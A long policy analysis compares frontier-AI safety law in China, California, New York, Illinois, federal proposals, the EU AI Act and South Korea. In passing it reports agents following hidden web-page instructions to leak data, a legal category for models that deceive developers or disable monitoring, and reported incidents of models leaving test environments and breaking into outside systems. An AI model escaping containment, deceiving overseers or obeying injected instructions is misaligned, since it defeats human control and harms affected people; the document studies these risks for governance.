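An open-source agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through China in early 2026 and made agent safety a practical problem for several ministries. AI Safety in China describes the warnings that followed. On 5 February, a vulnerability database under the industry ministry carried a warning of high security risks in some versions. In mid-March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that web pages could hide instructions that made the agent leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security warned that the agent could spread misinformation, in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" named after the software's mascot.

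TC260 then drafted a practice guide for users on OpenClaw, from installation to removal. Thirteen Chinese companies had already signed voluntary commitments on agent safety in early February. TC260 also published a 90-page report on agents in general, which AI Safety in China summarises. The report matches 11 threats with countermeasures across an agent's abilities to perceive, plan, remember and act. Most of the threats are ordinary operational risks, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The report's limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene suggest some concern about loss of control as well.

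In May 2026 the authorities issued opinions on agents. Chinese government "opinions" are policy documents that guide officials and industry. They carry more political weight than a committee's technical guide, but companies do not normally face fines for departing from them. Version 3.0 of the framework followed in September, with a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents.

### From framework to filing condition

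The framework has its greatest practical effect when regulators turn parts of it into standards and rules. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 with NIST's framework as non-binding guidance, but they expect China to convert its guidance into binding standards much faster. Labelling provides a dated example:

- September 2024: TC260 recommends standards and regulations for visible and hidden labels in version 1.0 of the framework.
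- January 2025: TC260 publishes a draft plan of the standards needed to put the framework into practice.
- March 2025: the CAC and three other bodies issue the labelling Measures, with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, on the form and position of labels.
- September 2025: the Measures and the standard take effect. Providers must now submit labelling materials when they file an algorithm or a security assessment.

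The whole process took a year. The CAC published a draft of the labelling Measures within days of version 1.0 of the framework, so officials must have started working on them before the framework came out. TC260 was partly announcing a rule that the CAC was already preparing.

TC260's February 2024 requirements for testing chatbots formed the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so companies may in principle ignore it, but a provider that needs a filing number has a strong reason to pass the tests its reviewers expect. AI Safety in China observed that the country's first national standards on AI security focused on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

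Standards for more severe risks are at an earlier stage. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. In January 2026 it released a draft practice guide on the secure use of AI, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), whose contributors included state banks, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. In March it created a working group for AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

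AI Safety in China lists the committee's priorities for 2026, which include risk grading, agent safety, safety guardrails and human-like services. The list has no separate entries for weapons knowledge, theft of model weights or loss of control, though work on agents or guardrails could cover parts of them.

### A general AI law

Scholars have drafted general AI laws for China, but the government has not published a draft of its own. The State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023. According to *AI Safety in China*, there was no rush to pass one as of mid-2025, although AI legislation in some form remained on the agenda.

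Two groups of scholars lead the unofficial drafting of an AI law. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has repeatedly revised its "AI Model Law", and another around the China University of Political Science and Law published its own draft in 2024. Both called for rules on extreme risks in early 2026, according to AI Safety in China. The Academy's outline for a fourth version would require developers of foundation models, including agents, to monitor and assess risks and to take technical measures against catastrophic crises that a loss of control could trigger. The two groups now share some members, which may make a common proposal more likely.

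In October 2026 the newsletter still called such texts "expert draft AI Laws". They have no legal force, and the legislature is not obliged to adopt them. The duties on AI providers remain scattered across departmental measures and older statutes.

### Content first, or frontier risks next?

Many observers see content control as the regulator's lasting priority. Sheehan and Singer identify control of politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary reasons. The 31 risks in the filing tests closely fit that description. Interest in frontier risks has also been limited outside the regulator. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, Chinese policy and industry circles still concentrated on filing, content compliance, copyright and American chip restrictions. AI Safety in China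 reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the CAC as being in no hurry to make new binding rules after those on generative AI, and as keeping its influence through TC260's yearly updates. On this view, the framework lets the CAC appear active while it avoids hard choices. The CAC has since resumed writing binding rules with its 2026 measures on human-like services, but these cover AI companions rather than weapons or the theft of model weights.

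Frontier risks have moved quickly into official work in China. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. In September, AI Safety in China reported that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers raised by researchers at Anthropic, an American AI developer. New AI export controls followed in October.

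Officials have also begun to describe the testing and oversight that binding rules would need. When version 3.0 came out, Wang Zhiwei of a CAC technical centre said there was still no regular testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components or weak guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. China National Radio's website (央广网) reported both remarks in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

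There is evidence that China is moving toward binding rules on frontier risks, but it is mostly benchmarks, drafts and speeches. The industry ministry's think tank announced tests for the first half of 2026 that covered only part of its new benchmark. The clearest sign of change would be a filing assessment that a model could fail for helping with a biological weapon or deceiving its testers.

AI agents are the most likely route to such a change. Agents that leak files or misuse their permissions already cause ordinary security incidents, which Chinese regulators are used to handling. The controls that prevent these incidents, such as narrow permissions and a reliable way to stop the agent, would also reduce the risk of losing control of a more capable system. TC260 could therefore put some frontier safeguards into a standard before officials agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

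## Catastrophic risk in American state laws and federal proposals

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, meaning a risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Congress has passed no such law, but President Trump has issued executive orders, including one against state AI laws and another asking companies to let officials examine new models before release.

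### California's second attempt

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader California bill than the later SB 53. Critics had objected that it created new liability for AI harms, required developers to build in a way to shut down their models, and made cloud companies verify their customers' identities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, describes SB 53 as the result of a year-long rethink. During that year, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended principles based on "trust but verify".

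Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, listed on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy as *SB 53*, contains none of the three provisions that critics had attacked.

### Who has to comply

SB 53 covers two tiers of developers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A business that only uses someone else's model has no duties under the act.

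A start-up with revenue of $40 million that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. If a company with revenue of $10 billion bought a controlling stake in the start-up, the start-up would count as large from the following year and would also have to write and publish a safety framework.

The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers face no fine under the act if they breach their publication and incident-reporting duties.

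### What counts as catastrophic

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
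- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, and risks from the federal government's lawful activity. It also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

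A model that explained how to spread a nerve agent could meet the definition even if a human gave every instruction, because the part on weapons has no condition about oversight. The second part would not cover a hacker who supervised a model throughout an attack. None of the parts mentions election deepfakes.

### The published framework

A large developer must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, which include:

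- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities;
- the measures it takes when a model reaches a threshold;
- its use of outside assessors;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- its response to critical safety incidents;
- the risks of using its models internally, including models that get around oversight.

The developer chooses the thresholds and the measures. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

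Every frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a transparency report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, but they must generally explain what kind of material they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

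Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. China's 2023 rules for generative AI, by contrast, do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

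1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

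The first and third kinds require only one injured person. The fourth requires no injury, so a developer could have to report a model that had disabled its monitoring even if an employee noticed before anything else happened.

SB 53 also protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern.

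Other employees do not get these protections, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to them. An engineer on a product team who discovered a danger would therefore have less legal protection than a member of the safety team.

A large developer that violates its own framework, fails to report an incident or publish a required document, or makes a materially misleading statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company that just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

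### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought the act close to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that it adopted California's revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent. The limit for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the limit for later ones fell from $30 million to $3 million.

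Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its main duties start a year later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's text of *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

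| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage; three limbs | Same | Same |
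| Framework | Ten topics | Same ten topics, "in detail" | Same ten topics |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Ordinary incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of confirming an incident or having reason to believe one occurred | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe one occurred |
| Urgent incident report | Within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
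| Whistleblower section | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, with a share of the costs | Every year, with a share of the costs |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

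The definitions are so similar that counting clauses would mean counting much the same text three times. The most important differences are in supervision. New York's office can make rules to implement the act and can consider further reporting requirements. The act also exempts universities' academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

Illinois also requires a large developer to hire an independent firm each year to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses internal controls and describes any material departures from the rules. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

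All three states allow a developer to follow an equivalent federal rule instead of some or all of the state's requirements. In California and New York, this covers incident reporting. In Illinois, it can cover the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires comparable independent audits.

### Putting "trust but verify" into practice

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie study of how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules. Acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 calls for companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, which officials can then check.

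The study identifies several decisions that will determine how well this works, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One member of the writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, so the study has ties to both the regulator and the industry.

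From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general must each publish a yearly anonymised report on the incidents and whistleblower reports they have reviewed. The Department of Technology's first yearly review of the act's definitions is due by the same date.

### Are the damage thresholds too high?

The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much serious harm. If an AI system stole $2 million from each of a thousand companies in unrelated attacks, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, objects more broadly to concentrating on frontier models. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that apply AI is just as important, and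 that frontier developers cannot do it alone.

Others find the scenarios far-fetched. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes the clause on evading control as a worry about a model becoming "semi-sentient". The statute does not require sentience, since a model can evade control without being conscious. The Carnegie study reports that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

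Defenders of the thresholds can reply that 50 casualties and $1 billion describe the danger a developer must look for in advance, so the duty to write a framework applies before anyone is hurt. They can also argue that a narrow definition keeps the law focused on dangers that ordinary product-safety and criminal law may handle badly, while those laws still cover smaller harms.

This defence works well for the framework duty but less well for incident reporting. If a model broke into an outside database and copied a million records without injuring anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it as a critical safety incident unless the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls. Such a near miss could be the evidence that "trust but verify" is meant to produce. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information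 about serious incidents.

### Should developers write their own rules?

A developer that writes its own framework can make it easy to follow. For example, company A might promise never to release a model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons, while company B promises only that senior managers will review such a model. If both release equally dangerous models after a review, A faces a penalty for breaking its stronger promise, but B has complied with its framework.

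Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of SB 53 supports this criticism, because it requires no audits or routine inspections.

In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends the three state laws' mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A legislature that had prescribed particular tests in 2024 might have missed the risks of agents that emerged later. Publication also lets researchers and customers compare companies' promises, and a company that quietly weakens its promise breaks the law.

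The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois act to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. Disclosure offers less protection against catastrophic risk, because someone living near the site of a biological attack cannot opt out of the risk the way an investor can by refusing to buy a company's shares.

Illinois's audit largely addresses the complaint about verification. It does less about weak frameworks, because the auditor checks compliance with the developer's own commitments and the act's general requirements, so Company B could pass. A bill proposed in the New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would go further by ordering regulators to set minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028.

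### Two executive orders

In December 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*, 2026). He used it to create a task force under the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and to urge Congress to regulate AI nationally, according to Beecher Local's *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire* (2026). The order also uses cuts in federal broadband funding to pressure states, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

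An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The task force would have to persuade a court that a particular law was invalid, or Congress would have to override it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act despite the order, and Illinois passed its own law seven months later.

The administration's position on frontier risks changed in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a shift in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyber operations. Bullock argues that the White House had previously dismissed national security concerns about AI and had mainly tried to override state safety laws.

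Executive Order 14409, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), followed at the start of June. Under its voluntary framework, companies give federal officials access to new models for a 30-day review before public release (Center for American Entrepreneurship, *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*).

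Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that such vetting should be mandatory and compares it to the checks the United States already makes on other products that affect health and safety. But the think tank warns that any system would depend on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, which it considers understaffed and underfunded.

### Proposals in Congress

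The most ambitious federal proposal is a bill that senators began negotiating in 2026. Senate majority leader John Thune led the talks with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would give developers a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026).

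Under a bill described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws.

This would go well beyond the state acts. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its statement of legislative intent, and it gives no official the power to stop a release. Under a duty of care, company B could no longer defend itself just by pointing to its weak framework, because the government could ask whether a management review was a reasonable response to the danger.

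The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts. They had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators would introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

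Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Bullock calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but considers it harmful overall as written because it would override too many state laws. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a separate framework for catastrophic risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that on the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

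| Federal measure | Stage by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365, against state AI laws | Issued December 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409, voluntary review of models | Issued June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Draft released June 2026; not enacted |
| Senate duty-of-care bill | Talks stalled in September 2026; not enacted |
| Cantwell's framework | Published October 2026; not enacted |
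| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House bill; not enacted |
| American AI Security Act | Proposal; not enacted |

Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects members of the next Congress to want stricter regulation. But President Trump could veto such legislation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

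### Should federal law override the states?

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can do this narrowly, for example by replacing only state rules on incident reports, or it can bar states from regulating frontier AI at all. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive and confusing. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute in response to Cantwell's framework, Londono (2026) says a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it unified the rules and overrode state laws.

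Existing state laws still conflict little for frontier developers. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually also meet California's 15-day deadline, although it has to send the reports to different offices. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has backed using the similarities between state laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

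The similarity may not last. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that states still disagree about definitions and scope in their frontier bills. Compliance could become harder if more states pass such laws or New York adopts stricter amendments.

Opponents of broad preemption worry about what would replace the state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would allow preemption only alongside a strong federal framework and only for the functions the federal government takes over. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

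If Congress overrode the state acts now and left Executive Order 14409 as the only federal scheme, large developers would no longer have enforceable duties and would face only a request for early access to their models. The Senate's proposal could protect the public better than the state laws do, but that would depend on how its final text defined reasonable steps and whether the testing body had enough staff to check them.

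## Systemic risk in EU law, and the laws of South Korea, Japan and Britain

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a company to withdraw an unsafe AI model from the market. American senators were still negotiating a similar power in September 2026. The EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. South Korea also has binding safety duties for very large models, while Japan relies on guidance and Britain has no AI statute.

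### What counts as systemic

The definition of systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, has three parts:

- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
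- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer through the companies that build products on the model to their customers.

Suppose a flaw in a frontier model lets users extract instructions for making a pathogen. If a thousand companies have built chatbots on that model, all thousand chatbots may have the flaw.

The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, unlike the American state laws. For example, a foreign government might use a frontier model to hold private conversations with ten million Europeans, each tailored to the listener's fears, to destroy their trust in the courts. This would be a systemic risk under EU law, because the campaign depends on an advanced model's ability to persuade and harms society on a large scale. It would not be a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53 if it injured nobody and damaged no property.

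A danger could also meet SB 53's definition without clearly meeting the EU's. If a Californian developer used a model only in its own laboratory, and the model escaped its control and injured 60 people at a nearby factory, the danger would meet SB 53's definition. It would be much less clear that it affected the EU market or could spread across a value chain.

### How a model gets the label

A model can come under the systemic-risk rules in two ways. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The provider can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes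 guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The second is designation by the Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It considers factors such as the model's capabilities, training data and number of users. The Commission explained in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. It could designate an efficient agent trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, if the agent could work for days without supervision and control other software.

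The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change within three months.

The Act has a lower compute threshold than the American state laws and no revenue test. A start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sold it in Europe would normally have all the Act's systemic-risk duties but no duties under SB 53. The Act applies to providers wherever they are based.

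### Four duties and a code

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties, on top of the documentation and copyright rules for general-purpose models:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

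Developers of open-source models must meet these duties too, although the Act exempts them from some documentation when their models do not carry systemic risk.

Words such as "adequate" leave a company unsure how much it has to do. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described its Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. In that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments. A signatory first writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risk, and then takes each model through five main steps:

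1. Identify the risks. The company lists the systemic risks the model could pose and works out scenarios in which each could cause harm.
2. Analyse them. It tests the model, gathers evidence from other sources, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Compare them with acceptance tiers. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests.
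4. Mitigate. It might filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests or release it to a few customers first. It must also protect the weights against theft. If the risk remains unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with development or release as planned.
5. Report. The company sends the AI Office a report with its results and its reasons for releasing the model.

For biological weapons, a company might set its first tier at helping a novice understand published research, its second at helping a novice make a known pathogen, and its third at helping an expert design a new one. If a model reached the second tier in tests but not the third, the company would still have to show that its safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable.

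Every signatory must assess four risks:

| Risk | What the company has to consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging |
| Loss of control | Whether people could become unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks |
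| Harmful manipulation | Whether someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

The company must also look for other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights. The first three compulsory risks overlap heavily with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but harmful manipulation does not appear there.

Signatories normally have to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own testers. They may skip this if the model is as safe as one already assessed or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

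- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A company still sets its own acceptance tiers, as in California, and could set weak ones. But it could not rely on them as it could in California, because Article 55 requires it to mitigate systemic risks whatever its framework permits. The AI Office can also run its own tests of the model. The public sees less than in California, because signatories give their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and publish only summaries, and only where these help to manage systemic risk.

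### Who signed, and what the others must do

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, so the number of signatures overstates its reach.

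A company that does not sign the Code has the same four duties. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with the Code and explain the gaps. A non-signatory without independent evaluators, for example, would have to explain why its own testing was good enough. The Commission also warns that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information.

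Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but does not guarantee that it does. The Commission must take the company's commitments into account when setting a fine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

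The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order safety measures, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far above the American states' penalties. Refusing to hand over information or blocking an evaluation can itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

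The Commission has few staff relative to these powers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A scientific panel of 60 experts also advises the Commission (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

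In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also reached outside systems during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

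Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman told providers to get their advanced models under control and mentioned recalls as a last resort. By October the EU was investigating both companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

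The companies could point to the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could reply that the duty to mitigate systemic risk expressly includes risks from a model's development. The preamble also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The exemption is weaker for a model already on sale than for one never released, because under the Commission's guidelines a model's life begins with its main training run and continues through later development.

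Timing complicates the case too. The Hugging Face break-in happened before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, although Article 55 already applied.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026. Its best-known change postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, a separate category based mainly on how people use AI. The rules for uses such as recruitment now start in December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start in August 2028.

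The Omnibus made almost no changes to the rules for models with systemic risk. It did not amend the 10^25 threshold, the four duties, the Commission's powers over models or the fines.

The Omnibus did change the Code's legal position by removing the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission must instead publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate. It can therefore no longer use approval to extend the Code to Meta and other companies that have not signed, though it can still write common rules if it finds the Code inadequate.

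The Omnibus also gave the AI Office the job of supervising most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. When investigating these systems, officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms. If the company refuses to cooperate, they can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. These powers would usually cover a frontier developer's chatbot, while the developer's separate duties as a model provider remain under the older rules.

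The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It supports the AI industry and sets duties on transparency, on "high-impact" uses such as medical care and lending, and on the safety of very large systems.

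The safety duties apply only to a system that meets three conditions:

- training used at least 10^26 FLOP;
- the system uses the most advanced AI technology;
- its risks could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The company must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life. It must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A large foreign company without an office in Korea must appoint a local representative to submit them.

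The three conditions make the law much narrower than its compute threshold suggests. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok-3's training compute is well above that threshold. But when the act took effect, officials said that no model met all three conditions, which meant the duties applied to no one.

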